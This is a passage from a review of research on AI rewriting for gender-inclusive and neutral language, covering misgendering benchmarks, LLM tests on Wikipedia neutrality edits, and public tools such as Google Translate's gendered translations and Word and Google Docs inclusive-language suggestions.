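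When the input said "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. When it said "they" or used no pronoun, they often added a gender that matched the stereotype, making nurses "she" and doctors "he". For roles with no stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models chose "he" more often than "she". In one humorous rewrite, a social worker whose gender was not given in the original became a "nice lady" and "graced us with her presence".

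Titles and family terms produced the highest rates, partly because of how the researchers counted. One text refers to a woman as both "Mrs. Thompson" and "they", because the study design required it. GPT-4o changed "they" to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. Overriding the writer's pronoun was a mistake, but most English speakers would write "she" if a text said "Mrs. Thompson" and had no pronoun. Occupations give the clearest evidence of stereotyping, since "social worker" contains no hint of gender, and they had the lowest rates.

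A further 2.2% of the data had problems outside these counts, mostly involving other people in the text or the writer:

- Eli Thompson, who cooked dinner "for the husband", acquired "her husband" in the rewrite, which assumes that anyone with a husband is a woman.
- A person about to marry Kelsey and call her "my wife" became "an honest man".
- A hunter who had strayed into a national park, and who never mentioned being male, "found himself" in a confrontation.
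- "We've just met Mr. Jackson next door. They seem fine" turned into a remark about "the Jacksons", and a roofer called "they" became "these guys".

The models sometimes made the opposite change, replacing the writers' "he" with "they" for a florist and a hairdresser. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when a person's gender went against the stereotype or there was no stereotype. The cases are few, but the pattern is worse than random neutralizing because it removes the details that would surprise a reader. The scoring allowed neutral pronouns, so it did not penalize these changes.

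Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies. Developers had evidently worked on the kind of sentence found in older bias tests, where a model must connect a pronoun to an occupation, and Kotek and colleagues think this is why the models handled occupations best. Finding out whether newer models have also improved on titles, spouses and singular "they" would require running the test again.

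### Which wording should be the default?

Scoring "they" for the florist as acceptable was a judgment that other people would make differently. A developer can set a model to use neutral wording for everyone, to follow the gender a person has stated, or to leave the author's wording alone.

**Neutral wording for everyone** is the older reform. Feminists have campaigned against masculine job titles for more than 50 years. Watson and colleagues cite a 1973 study by Bem and Bem, which found that women were less likely to apply for jobs described in masculine terms. A single form for everyone weakens the link between a job and a gender, and a program can apply it without knowing anything about the person.

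The strongest objection is that neutral words can themselves be insulting. Misgendering means referring to people with words for a gender that isn't theirs. Degendering means using neutral words for people to avoid acknowledging a gender they have stated, and it happens to trans people in particular. For example, a colleague who uses "he" and "she" for everyone else but always "they" for a trans woman is declining to call her a woman.

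Defenders of the neutral default can reply that a rule applied to everybody singles nobody out, and that software has no motive to insult. That reply works for a program that neutralizes everybody, but not for the models in the ProText study, which neutralized a male florist and left people who fit the stereotype unchanged. The reply is also much stronger for nouns than for pronouns. A trans woman whom the text calls a "firefighter" can still be "she" in the next sentence, but if the program replaces "she" as well, nothing in the text acknowledges her gender.

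**Following stated identity** is the position of trans-inclusive reformers. They want neutral words for people whose gender is unknown and, for everyone else, the words they have chosen. They argue that people know their own gender better than an editor or a program does, and that mistakes about it hurt them. Watson and colleagues cite research, including a 2024 study of nonbinary people in Canada, that associates misgendering with poorer mental health.

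Like the 2021 English rewriters, general language models seldom have any record of how people want to be described. The pronouns the author chose are often the only evidence, and they may be wrong. Even a correct pronoun doesn't settle which noun to use, since a woman who uses "she" may dislike being called a "firewoman". Feminists also object that if women and men can keep gendered titles, neutral ones come to seem meant only for nonbinary people. The four models in the role-noun study behaved much like this, with neutral nouns close to compulsory for nonbinary people and optional for everybody else.

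Leaving the author's wording alone by default fits the ordinary meaning of an edit. Someone who asks for a funnier message has not asked to change how it describes the people in it, and the author may know the gender of the florist they mention. This default also respects writers who chose "outdoorsperson" on purpose.

One objection to keeping the author's wording is that the wording may be wrong. Somebody may write "chairman" of a woman out of habit, or "he" of a colleague who uses "they", and a program that polishes only the rest of the sentence keeps the mistake. In machine translation, the author may not have chosen a gender at all, because the program added the "she". A tool could leave the text unchanged and flag the word, which would meet most of this objection wherever a person reads the suggestions.

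In practice the three defaults differ less than the argument suggests:

| Original text | Neutral for everyone | Stated identity | Author's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A social worker, no pronoun | No gender | No gender | No gender |
| A florist called "he" | "they" | "he", unless the florist says otherwise | "he" |
| "Fireman", about a woman who uses "she" | "firefighter" | "firefighter" or "firewoman" | "fireman" |
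| "She", about a person who uses "they" | "they" | "they" | "she" |

No side in the dispute permits adding a gender that the text doesn't contain, which was the most common fault in the ProText study, so developers could fix that without settling the dispute. The sides disagree about people whose gender the text already states. Following a person's stated identity seems the best rule for pronouns whenever the model has that information. The feminist case is stronger for job titles, because a neutral title does the individual little harm. Watson and colleagues point out that different users may want different strategies, which suggests offering a setting, though someone must still choose the default.

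### Automatic checks that disagree

A developer who has picked a default needs to check whether the model keeps to it. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compares two common automatic ways of measuring misgendering. Given the opening "Reise's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs. Reise was very stoic.", one method puts each possible pronoun into the next sentence and finds the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. The other lets the model continue the text and checks the first pronoun it writes.

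They adapted three existing test sets so that both methods could run on the same cases, and tested six open models. The methods gave contradictory results on 20.2% of cases, and on 24.2% when the person's pronoun was "xe". On the test set that the Reise example comes from, the correlation between the methods was close to zero for nearly every model. On another set, built for measuring what models write, it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The methods probably differ because models seldom write anything like the artificial sentences, so the probabilities of those sentences are a poor guide to what the models do write.

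Two of the researchers then read 2,400 continuations themselves, agreeing on 96% of a shared sample. Checking only the first pronoun missed cases where the wrong one came later, and it raised false alarms when a pronoun referred to someone else in the story. It also missed gendered words other than pronouns. For example, some models wrote that Elizabeth "is a girl" after the statement that Elizabeth's pronouns are "he/him/his".

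Models also avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name or job. Llama 3.1 70B did this particularly often for people who use "xe", while it used the other pronouns correctly. A test that counts only wrong pronouns would give such a text a perfect score. Whether the text deserves that score depends on the dispute about defaults, because people have some reason to feel degendered when a text avoids their pronouns but uses everyone else's. Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model the way people will use it, which for a rewriting model means reading its rewrites.

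### Neopronouns, from 8% to nearly 100%

*MISGENDERED* (2023) tests language models on artificial sentences. Each item lists a person's pronouns in every form, such as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", followed by a sentence with a blank for the model to fill. Models from that period chose the right word 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns. Giving them a few worked examples raised the neopronoun figure to between 45% and 65%.

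Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, repeated the test with five newer models, using the versions available in July 2025. They call the extended test MISGENDERED+. These are the scores without worked examples:

| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | Eight neopronouns (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3% to 98.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
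| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9% to 85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1% to 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2% to 70.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no trouble with neopronouns, and Claude did better on "xe" than on "he". Tang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek and the Qwen models did worse because they were trained on less English text, but that is hard to believe of DeepSeek, which also failed on "she". DeepSeek may have misinterpreted the task, since worked examples raised its overall score from 27.8% to 88.5%.

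They added a reverse task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and has to say whether the person is male, female or nonbinary. GPT-4o was right 99.2% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4 called a person with a feminine name and the pronoun "he" male in only 41.7% of cases, so names evidently still influenced it. The scoring is debatable because it assumes that pronouns indicate a person's gender, and some nonbinary people use "he" or "she".

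High scores on fill-in-the-blank tests show that a model can pick the right form from a list. Rewriting a page is harder, because the model has to keep using an uncommon pronoun in sentences it writes itself. Kotek and colleagues left neopronouns out of their test because the models already handled "they" badly and had done no better with neopronouns in informal trials. Adding them later would take little work, since eight people who regularly use neopronouns read the texts and confirmed that a program could produce the new versions by replacing "they" wherever it refers to the person described.

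## How general language models apply neutrality rules, 2023 to 2026

A model's pronouns are easy to check, but neutral viewpoint is much harder, although Wikipedia publishes a long policy explaining it. The rewriters trained on Wikipedia edits learned only from editors' corrections, not from that policy. Users can include the policy in a general language model's instructions, and the model's training data almost certainly included Wikipedia.

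Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Like an AI*, tested whether written rules are enough to make a model judge and edit as Wikipedia's editors do. They tested ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral Medium, and first released the study in 2024. The Signpost (2026), a newsletter for Wikipedia editors, calls ChatGPT 3.5 "by now rather dated". The other two are not much newer, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

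### Telling biased sentences from neutral ones

Ashkinaze and colleagues first tested detection, using 300 sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, the collection of neutrality edits from 2019. Half were originals that an editor had changed, and half were corrected versions. The model had to label each sentence biased or neutral and give a reason.

The prompts used three definitions of neutrality. The shortest was only an instruction to act as an expert encyclopedia editor. The second listed five principles from Wikipedia's policy, such as not stating opinions as facts. The third focused on loaded wording, the only kind of violation in the corpus. Each definition was tested alone and with ten labeled examples from the same subject area. With three models, this made 18 combinations and about 5,400 judgments.

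| Model | Accuracy across the six prompts | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 53% to 57% | Calling neutral sentences biased |
| Mistral Medium | 57% to 61% | Calling biased sentences neutral |
| GPT-4 | 59% to 63% | Both about equally |

The models averaged 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither the policy text nor the examples made a statistically significant difference to any model's accuracy. The researchers also had GPT-4 write reasons for 20 training examples and added these to the prompt. This gave the study's best result, 64%, but on a test of about 90 sentences that is no real improvement on 63%.

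Each model kept favoring the same label, biased or neutral, when the prompt changed. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the sentences biased, although only 50% were. Adding examples lowered this to 59% but barely changed its accuracy. A developer who used ChatGPT 3.5 to find sentences to rewrite would therefore have selected many neutral ones.

Faulty labels in the test account for some of the models' difficulty, but apparently not much. A "neutral" label means only that one editor was satisfied with the sentence at one time. When Ashkinaze and colleagues simulated the rate of faulty pairs that Pryzant and colleagues had estimated, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Even at the higher rate found in WIKIBIAS, a perfect judge who guessed on the faulty pairs would score over 90%.

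Missing context probably matters more. For example, the models usually failed to flag a sentence saying that a bill "protects Americans against discrimination based on their genetic information". An editor had changed it for neutrality, but nothing in it looks like an opinion. Someone who knows the article might see the problem at once.

The models did best on sentences with an obviously loaded word, such as a novel's "brilliant demonstration" of a theme. But relying on such words led to mistakes when a sentence was reporting someone else's opinion. One sentence reported that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a "hypocrite" for not supporting armed guards in schools while his own children had armed protection. GPT-4 flagged "hypocrite" as an opinion stated as fact, but the sentence attributes the opinion to the advertisement, as the policy requires. Removing the word would misrepresent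 what the advertisement said.

Mistral Medium made the same mistake with a sentence about Iran's rulers, who had denounced the necktie as a "decadent symbol of western oppression". ChatGPT 3.5 flagged the word "Zionist" in a description of Lehi, a Zionist paramilitary group in British-ruled Palestine, apparently because the word often appears in controversies.

*Does Welsh media need a review?* (2026), a study of political bias on a Welsh news site, had to deal with the same confusion. In its example, "Plaid criticised the devastating policy", the word "devastating" comes from the party, Plaid Cymru, and isn't aimed at it. A dedicated sentiment model could not separate speaker from target well enough, so the study used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Newer models may well handle the "hypocrite" sentence correctly, but nobody seems to have published results of the full detection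 test for the strongest models of 2026.

Training helps but has not solved the problem. *Subjective Multi-Bias Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) trained a small Llama 2 model from 2023 on the WIKIBIAS data to recognize types of bias. The model's macro-F1, which gives each type equal weight, was 0.26 higher than the baseline but still only 0.59 out of 1.

### GPT-4 as an editor

In the second test, Ashkinaze and colleagues told GPT-4 that each of 200 sentences was biased and asked it to fix them, using four prompts. Two prompts had it rewrite the sentence directly. The other two had it critique the sentence first and then revise it, a method called constitutional AI. One prompt of each kind also told it to change as few words as possible.

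The evaluation compared the words GPT-4 removed with the words the Wikipedia editor removed, ignoring common words such as "the". Recall and precision therefore measure only deletions.

| Prompt | Recall | Precision | BLEU against the editor's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique first | .89 | .29 | 23 |
| Critique first, change as little as possible | .82 | .36 | 44 |
| Rewrite directly | .77 | .37 | 48 |
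| Rewrite directly, change as little as possible | .67 | .47 | 64 |

Recall averaged .79 and precision .37 across the four prompts, and prompts with higher precision had lower recall. Precision was below .5 even with the most restrained prompt, so most of the words GPT-4 cut were words the editor had kept.

The precision figures also overstate GPT-4's performance, because they exclude everything it added. On average, GPT-4 removed 5.8 words per sentence and added 8.0, while editors removed 2.4 and added 1.4. Editors usually neutralize a sentence by removing something, whereas GPT-4 tended to add explanations or qualifications. The paper doesn't report a BLEU score for unchanged copies of the sentences, but it would probably have been higher than 64, because the editors changed an average of fewer than four words, not counting common ones, in sentences of about 27 words.

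The extra words sometimes reintroduced bias. One caption called Mathew Brady a "noted" photographer. The editor deleted the adjective, but GPT-4, after writing a critique, replaced it with "widely recognized for his contributions to photography". Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) complained that language models often break the neutrality policy with overly positive or promotional wording like this.

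Other additions were needlessly cautious. GPT-4 added a warning to a sentence about which operating systems supported a feature, saying that support "can vary" and that readers should check the documentation. Two of the researchers read 48 rewrites and found unnecessary additions in 14, lost information in 3 and invented facts in none.

The direct prompt changed a claim in a sentence about a language spoken on the island of Java. The original began with "Unfortunately" and stated that people rarely use the language, "especially because" they think it is out of date. GPT-4 dropped "Unfortunately", as the editor had, but also changed "especially because" to "possibly because". The second change makes the claim more cautious and is unrelated to neutrality.

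Quoting the policy seems to help more with rewriting than with detection. *TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to produce realistic machine-written edits for testing programs that detect AI text. A prompt with a detailed account of the policy and five examples raised BLEU against the editors' versions from 34 to 55 in English. The longer prompt apparently made the model edit more like a Wikipedian, but the share of its output that a classifier rated neutral rose only from 90% to 91%.

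### Why readers preferred the model's version

Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked 147 American adults to compare GPT-4's rewrites with the editors'. Each person saw ten original sentences, each with one rewrite by an editor and one by GPT-4, and did not know which was which. GPT-4's versions came from the two prompts that asked for minimal changes.

Readers chose GPT-4's version over the editors' as more neutral about 70% of the time. They also chose it as more fluent 65% of the time when GPT-4 rewrote the text directly and 57% of the time when it wrote a critique first. In a small follow-up, 20 people could also answer that there was no substantial difference, and did so in 21% of cases. They still chose GPT-4's version more often than the editors', by 56% to 15% with the direct prompt and by 61% to 25% with the critique.

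This result is compatible with a precision below one half, because precision counts every change the editor didn't make as a mistake. A reader who sees two finished sentences has no reason to count such a change against the model, and may like it. With these prompts GPT-4 made 67% to 82% of the removals that the editors made, so readers often saw the editor's correction with further softening.

The further softening could look like an improvement to people who don't know the subject. In a sentence about a wrestler's "gimmick", the editor kept the word, but GPT-4 replaced it with "persona" when given the critique prompt. Ashkinaze and colleagues say the model arguably followed the policy better than the editor here. But "gimmick" is the ordinary term in professional wrestling for the character a wrestler plays, and an editor who knew that had no reason to remove it.

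Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better grammar also swayed readers, and that developers train chat models to write text people like. The display may have influenced readers too, because it marked the changes in each version, and the one with more marks could have looked more thoroughly corrected. The readers received no sources, so they could judge how a sentence sounded but not whether it described the facts fairly.

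Readers and researchers also disagreed about how often rewriting removed information. Readers thought GPT-4 had removed information in about 41% of its rewrites and the editors in 40% of theirs, whereas the researchers saw lost information in 3 of the 48 rewrites they checked. The readers and researchers followed the same instructions but evidently had different ideas of what counts as information.

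### Detect, explain, rewrite

Rewriting with GPT-4 worked much better than detection partly because GPT-4 was given sentences already identified as biased. A tool that works on whole articles has to find those sentences itself. *UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit in which a language model marks each biased phrase, names the type of bias, rates its severity, explains the decision and proposes a replacement. The model also produces a neutral version of the whole text.

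The researchers trained two small Qwen models for this, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. They tested both on 350 news sentences from outside the training data, half of them biased, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the results.

| Measure | 8-billion model | 4-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias removed from biased sentences | 60.6% | 57.5% |
| Biased words found | 71% | 85% |
| Quality of the replacement phrases (out of 5) | 3.58 | 3.88 |
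| Recognizing unbiased sentences (out of 5) | 4.16 | 3.44 |
| Avoiding needless rewriting (out of 5) | 4.44 | 3.97 |
| Invented content | 3.6% | 5.3% |

The smaller model found more of the biased words but also interfered more with unbiased sentences. Its median score for recognizing unbiased sentences was 2, compared with 5 for the larger model. The smaller model apparently flagged bias in about half of the unbiased sentences, which is not much better than ChatGPT 3.5 had done on Wikipedia.

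The table can rank these two models but gives little evidence of how good they are. Radwan and colleagues report no human ratings or scores for other systems, and the judge is a small model from 2024. They describe the toolkit as a review assistant and warn against treating it as a final authority on neutrality. That seems right, and its explanations suit that role because an editor can read why the toolkit flagged something and reject the flag.

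### Giving the model only the rules that apply

Wikipedia's neutrality policy is about 15,000 words long, and most of it is irrelevant to any one sentence. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a program finds the passages most similar to the input and adds them to the prompt. Sun, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *Beyond Similarity* that similarity is the wrong test for choosing rules. If a sentence describes Hamas as a "militant organization", the most similar passages discuss how to describe political movements. But the rule it breaks is about disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, and that rule shares few words with the sentence.

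Their method, called TAG, works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the policy into 119 short rules, each with a condition and an action. A vague condition such as "the text is biased" won't do. It has to be something a program can check, for example that the sentence contains a judgment in the author's voice without attributing it to anyone.
2. For each sentence, the model considers every rule separately and answers yes or no to whether the condition holds. It doesn't see the action, so that an attractive remedy can't influence the answer.
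3. The model rewrites the sentence, using only the actions of the rules that matched. It may not add facts or sources.

The test of TAG used 107 sentences from the noticeboard where Wikipedia editors discuss neutrality disputes, each with an editor's description of the problem. The rewriting models, DeepSeek-V4 and a smaller Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, did not see these descriptions. A language model acting as judge was given the description and decided whether the rewrite had fully fixed the problem. It also rated from 1 to 5 how well the rewrite preserved the facts.

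| Guidance in the prompt | DeepSeek-V4: fixed | DeepSeek-V4: facts preserved | Qwen3: fixed | Qwen3: facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 4.70 | 6.5% | 4.94 |
| Most similar passages (best setting) | 60.8% | 4.44 | 58.9% | 3.79 |
| All the rules | 63.5% | 4.24 | 62.6% | 3.99 |
| Only the rules that apply (TAG) | 68.2% | 4.13 | 64.5% | 3.70 |

Some guidance was clearly better than none, but the first row may exaggerate the difference. Under the published rewriting instructions, the model must leave a sentence unchanged if no rule in the prompt applies. If the models without guidance received the same instructions, they were in effect told to leave every sentence unchanged. Qwen3's near-perfect score for preserving facts suggests that it mostly copied the input.

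TAG has a small advantage over giving the model all the rules at once, five more sentences out of 107 with DeepSeek-V4. Two university students also rated 40 of the cases without knowing which method had produced each rewrite. They judged the problem fixed in 92.4% of the rewrites made with TAG, 85.0% of those made with all the rules and 65.0% of those made with similar passages. TAG's lead over similar passages was statistically significant, but its lead over all the rules was not. The experiment best supports breaking a policy into checkable rules. Choosing among them makes the prompt much shorter (an average of 21 rules per sentence for DeepSeek-V4) and may improve the result a little.

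DeepSeek-V4 also shows the familiar trade-off between changing a text and keeping its content. In the table, each increase in fixed problems comes with a lower score for preserving facts.

Other projects' success rates are not directly comparable with these, because the projects used different texts and judges and meant different things by "removed bias." *AutoJourn* (2026) neutralizes machine-written news with a BART model trained on the Wikipedia edits, and reports a bias reduction of 84.7%, or 91.5% with a general language model as a backup. In *Neutralizing the Narrative* (2025), the best of three prompts for GPT-4o mini removed all biased language from 44.8% of the most heavily biased news paragraphs. Better measurement would not settle which figure is right, because people disagree about what neutral means.

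### Whether wording can be neutral at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, give three reasons why no text or system can be politically neutral. The ideal of neutrality already favors certain values, such as tolerance; the middle of the political spectrum is itself a position; and doing nothing tends to help whoever is stronger. The last reason applies to deletion, the Wikipedia editor's main tool. For example, replacing "exploitation" of leased labor with "use" also benefited the man accused of exploitation.

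Philosophers have reached similar conclusions. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), John Rawls argued that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold together. For example, encyclopedia editors might apply one rule to every article (procedure) without wishing to help any side (aim), but the articles could still make one side look better (effect).

Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up on neutrality, which they treat as a matter of degree, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz. For rewriting, this answers most of the objection, because a rewriter only has to produce a sentence that is more neutral than the original. Few people would dispute that deleting "brilliant" from a plot summary does this. The argument that neutrality is impossible is stronger for pairs such as "liberated" and "captured", where each side may see the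 other's word as the biased one.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy avoids part of the problem because it requires less than its name suggests. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Wikimedia Foundation staff, explains that the policy requires an impartial summary of what reliable sources state, so an article may be harsh if its sources are. It also stresses that articles become neutral through many edits by people who disagree, so a single edit may look partisan and still be part of a process that works.

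Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, rejects this account. In *Even Claude finds bias throughout Wikipedia* (2026), he argues that the rules on "undue weight" and "fringe theories" abandon neutrality, and that "the establishment point of view" would be a more honest name for the policy. As evidence, he publishes Claude's analysis of articles on ten topics. Sanger objects to the policy's effect, while its defenders point to its procedure, so they could both be right about the same article. Claude's analysis can't settle the dispute, because its verdict depends on whether it was judging effect or procedure.

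Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues at Google (2025), in *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chatbot to answer questions on disputed subjects. They started from Wikipedia's policy but dropped its preference for scientific sources, so that a widespread moral view can carry as much weight as a peer-reviewed study. They wanted readers to understand people they disagree with, and they left out subjects on which scientists agree. Their best model met their standard of neutrality in 99% of its answers. An editor applying Wikipedia's rules might reject many of those answers, and Hoffmann and colleagues leave open which definition is right.

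### Three ways to score the same sentence

In one example from testing GPT-4, a Wikipedia article stated that a clinic offering herbal medicine and acupuncture "can treat" many conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which is, if anything, more confident. GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" after a critique and "provides services for" when it rewrote the text directly.

If neutrality is a rule, a scorer checks whether the sentence still breaks it. "Claims to treat" passes because it no longer states a contested medical assertion as fact, and Ashkinaze and colleagues preferred it to the editor's version. But "claims" also casts doubt on the clinic, which the same rules discourage. Even with detailed rules, someone has to decide which one applies to the sentence. The fix rate in the TAG experiment avoids this difficulty because it measures only whether the problem an editor had described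 was fixed.

If neutrality is whatever editors agree on, the scorer compares the rewrite with their edits and counts "claims to treat" as an error. Precision, recall and exact match work this way. But the reference records one editor's decision at one moment, while the editing may have gone on for years. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite the article on clean coal technology, in which 39 facts went through 142 rewrites over three years. It would be fairer to ask several editors whether they would accept the change, or to put it into the article and see whether it lasts. Both take much longer than computing BLEU, and the second means experimenting on a public encyclopedia.

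If neutrality is how a text strikes its readers, the scorer has to ask them, and their answer for the clinic probably depends on what they think of herbal medicine. A 70% preference then describes the 147 people who took part, and the paper lists their gender, age and education but not their political views. For a disputed subject, acceptance by readers on both sides would be a more informative result, because an average can hide that one side loves a version and the other finds it insulting.

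Researchers increasingly use language models to judge neutrality, but they still have to choose a definition of it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two encyclopedias, had four models from different developers rate articles for neutrality, using a definition based on Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers reworded the prompt, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. This suggests that the ratings are consistent but not that they are accurate, since ChatGPT 3.5 and Mistral Medium were also consistent, in opposite directions. Johnson and colleagues add that most commercial models were trained on Wikipedia, which makes their ratings of it questionable.

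Ashkinaze and colleagues consider a panel of Wikipedia editors the ideal standard of comparison, but note that such experts may be hard to recruit.

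## Rewriting tools in public use and their effects on people, 2018 to 2026

Most of the systems described so far are research prototypes. Since 2018, Google, Microsoft and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, have offered related tools to the public. Users can complain about these tools, and the organizations can turn them off.

### Google Translate: one translation, then a rewrite

Until December 2018, Google Translate gave a single translation for each query and tended to translate doctors as men and nurses as women. Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that the website would show feminine and masculine translations of some single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese or Spanish, and of phrases and sentences from Turkish into English. The Turkish "o bir doktor" would produce both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

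This first version did no rewriting. The Google engineer Melvin Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, describes three steps:

1. A classifier decided whether the Turkish text left the person's gender open. A list of pronouns was not enough, because "Biliyor mu?" contains no pronoun and can mean "Does she know?" or "Does he know?". Google trained the classifier on thousands of examples that people had labeled, and estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous.
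2. The translation model translated the text twice, once with a tag asking for a feminine version and once with a tag asking for a masculine one.
3. A final check compared the two versions. If they differed in anything but gender, the user saw only the default translation.

The check rejected too many pairs because the model produced the two translations independently, so one might have "physician" where the other had "doctor". Johnson (2020), in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*, reports that the system failed to show both genders for up to 40% of eligible queries. Each new source language would also have needed its own classifier and labeled examples.

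In 2020 Google therefore switched to rewriting for translations into English from Turkish, Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. The new system translates the text once. If the result has a "he" or "she" that the original didn't specify, a rewriter produces the other version, and a check confirms that only the gender has changed. Since the second version starts from the first, the two have little reason to differ in other ways. (For English to Spanish, Google kept the three-step method.)

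Google made its training pairs by swapping masculine and feminine pronouns in a large collection of English text, using a language model to resolve ambiguous cases such as "her", as Sun and colleagues later did. It then trained a small Transformer on the pairs in both directions, adding variations in punctuation and capitalization so that the model could handle untidy input. The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

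Johnson evaluated the whole system by its bias reduction, the relative drop in the share of translations that pick a gender the original leaves open. If that share falls from 90% with the old system to 45% with the new one, the reduction is 50%. For Turkish, bias reduction rose from 60% with the 2018 method to 95% with rewriting, and it was at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. When the system showed two translations, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

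These are Google's own figures, and Johnson does not say how many sentences they are based on. Offering "he" and "she" also earns full credit on this measure, although some people use neither. In 2018 Google said it was thinking about non-binary gender. In June 2026 its help page still described only feminine and masculine translations, for single words in several languages and for short phrases and sentences in fewer.

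Johnson planned to extend the work to whole documents, which is much harder. Two versions are enough for a sentence about one person, but a page about ten people whose gender is unknown has 1,024 possible combinations, so a user would have to specify each person's gender.

For unsupported languages and text lengths, users still get only one translation, with the gender guessed. Soon after the 2018 launch, Slator, a news site about the translation industry, reported that Vanmassenhove had objected that "I am a nurse" would still be translated as feminine in French and Spanish, and "I am a surgeon" as masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was translated as masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" as feminine.

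Google Translate's default translations still favoured masculine forms in 2025. *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian* (2025) tested 157 gender-neutral English words, for which Google Translate returned 91 masculine Italian forms and 32 feminine ones. The study apparently counted one translation per word, so its result does not cover cases where the website shows both forms. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) describes rewriting and the other remedies for gender bias in translation as "only partially effective" and hard to scale to modern systems.

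### Inclusive-language suggestions in Word and Google Docs

Users have found it much harder to accept writing assistants' comments on their own words than the alternatives Google Translate adds to machine translations.

Microsoft added inclusive-language suggestions to Word in 2020. According to Microsoft's *New AI tools help writers be more clear, concise and inclusive*, they cover age, ability, gender, sexual orientation, religion, ethnic slurs and outdated geopolitical terms, and would suggest "firefighter" for "fireman". Native speakers and linguists in 20 languages write the rules for Word's grammar and clarity checks. They also advise on which inclusiveness suggestions have no good equivalent in a language or might be unwelcome in a market.

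Microsoft Office subscribers have to turn on the inclusive language suggestions. Ithaca College's *How to Use the Inclusive Language Check in Microsoft Office* lists nine settings, including one for gender-specific language and another for gender-neutral pronouns, so a writer can accept help with job titles and decline it for pronouns. A reviewer for The Next Web (2020) found the checks "not terribly refined".

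Microsoft's team had trouble with singular "they". The grammar checker in Word and Outlook cannot distinguish deliberate use from a mistake, and the team decided that it would not mark "they are taking their final exams" as an error when "they" refers to one person. Susan Hendrich, who managed the work, called this a good first step but worried that somebody might type "they" by mistake in a cover letter, get no warning and miss out on the job.

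ABC15 reported that a preview of Google's assistant for Google Docs suggested "chairperson" for "chairman". On March 31, 2022, Google (2022) announced suggestions on word choice, active voice, conciseness and inclusive language, along with warnings about potentially inappropriate words. A purple underline marked the text, and the writer could accept or reject each suggestion. The features were on by default for many business and education customers, but individual users could turn them off.

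Within weeks, journalists were publishing examples of bad suggestions. Most of the well-known ones come from Vice's *Google’s AI-Powered ‘Inclusive Warnings’ Feature Is Very Broken* (2022):

| Text | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| "landlord" | Suggested "property owner" or "proprietor" |
| "Motherboard", the name of Vice's technology site | Warned that the word might not be inclusive to all readers |
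| "for all mankind", in John F. Kennedy's inaugural address | Suggested "for all humankind" |
| "policemen", in Valerie Solanas's *SCUM Manifesto* | Suggested "police officers" |
| An interview in which the former Klan leader David Duke uses racial slurs and talks about hunting Black people | Nothing |

Vice agreed that "police officers" is more accurate than "policemen", but objected that the assistant reacted to words without regard to what the writer was doing with them. Flagging "mankind" is reasonable in a new mission statement, but changing it in Kennedy's speech would misquote him, just as neutralizing a campaign speech misquotes the speaker. "Motherboard" was a name. The lack of any warning about the Duke text is the most damaging example, because it suggests that a text full of hatred could pass if it avoided the words the system had learned to act on. The Duke text also contained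 a slur, which is hard to explain in a product meant to warn about inappropriate words.

Other critics objected even to correct suggestions. Silkie Carlo, director of the British privacy group Big Brother Watch, called them "deeply intrusive" and described them as speech-policing, according to NextShark's *Google pauses new feature that suggested ‘inclusive language’ replacements after heavy criticism*. The Washington Times (2022) quoted Allen Mendenhall, a business school dean, who thought the software could move faster than language normally evolves. The historian Jonathan Zimmerman told the same newspaper that suggestions were fine, but that the problem begins when institutions require the new wording.

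Zimmerman's distinction seems right, but it is less clear at work. Google sold these features to companies and schools, and an employee who sees a purple line under "landlord" in the company's word processor may reasonably wonder whether the company wants the word changed. The question comes up less under Microsoft's arrangement, because the writer has asked for the advice.

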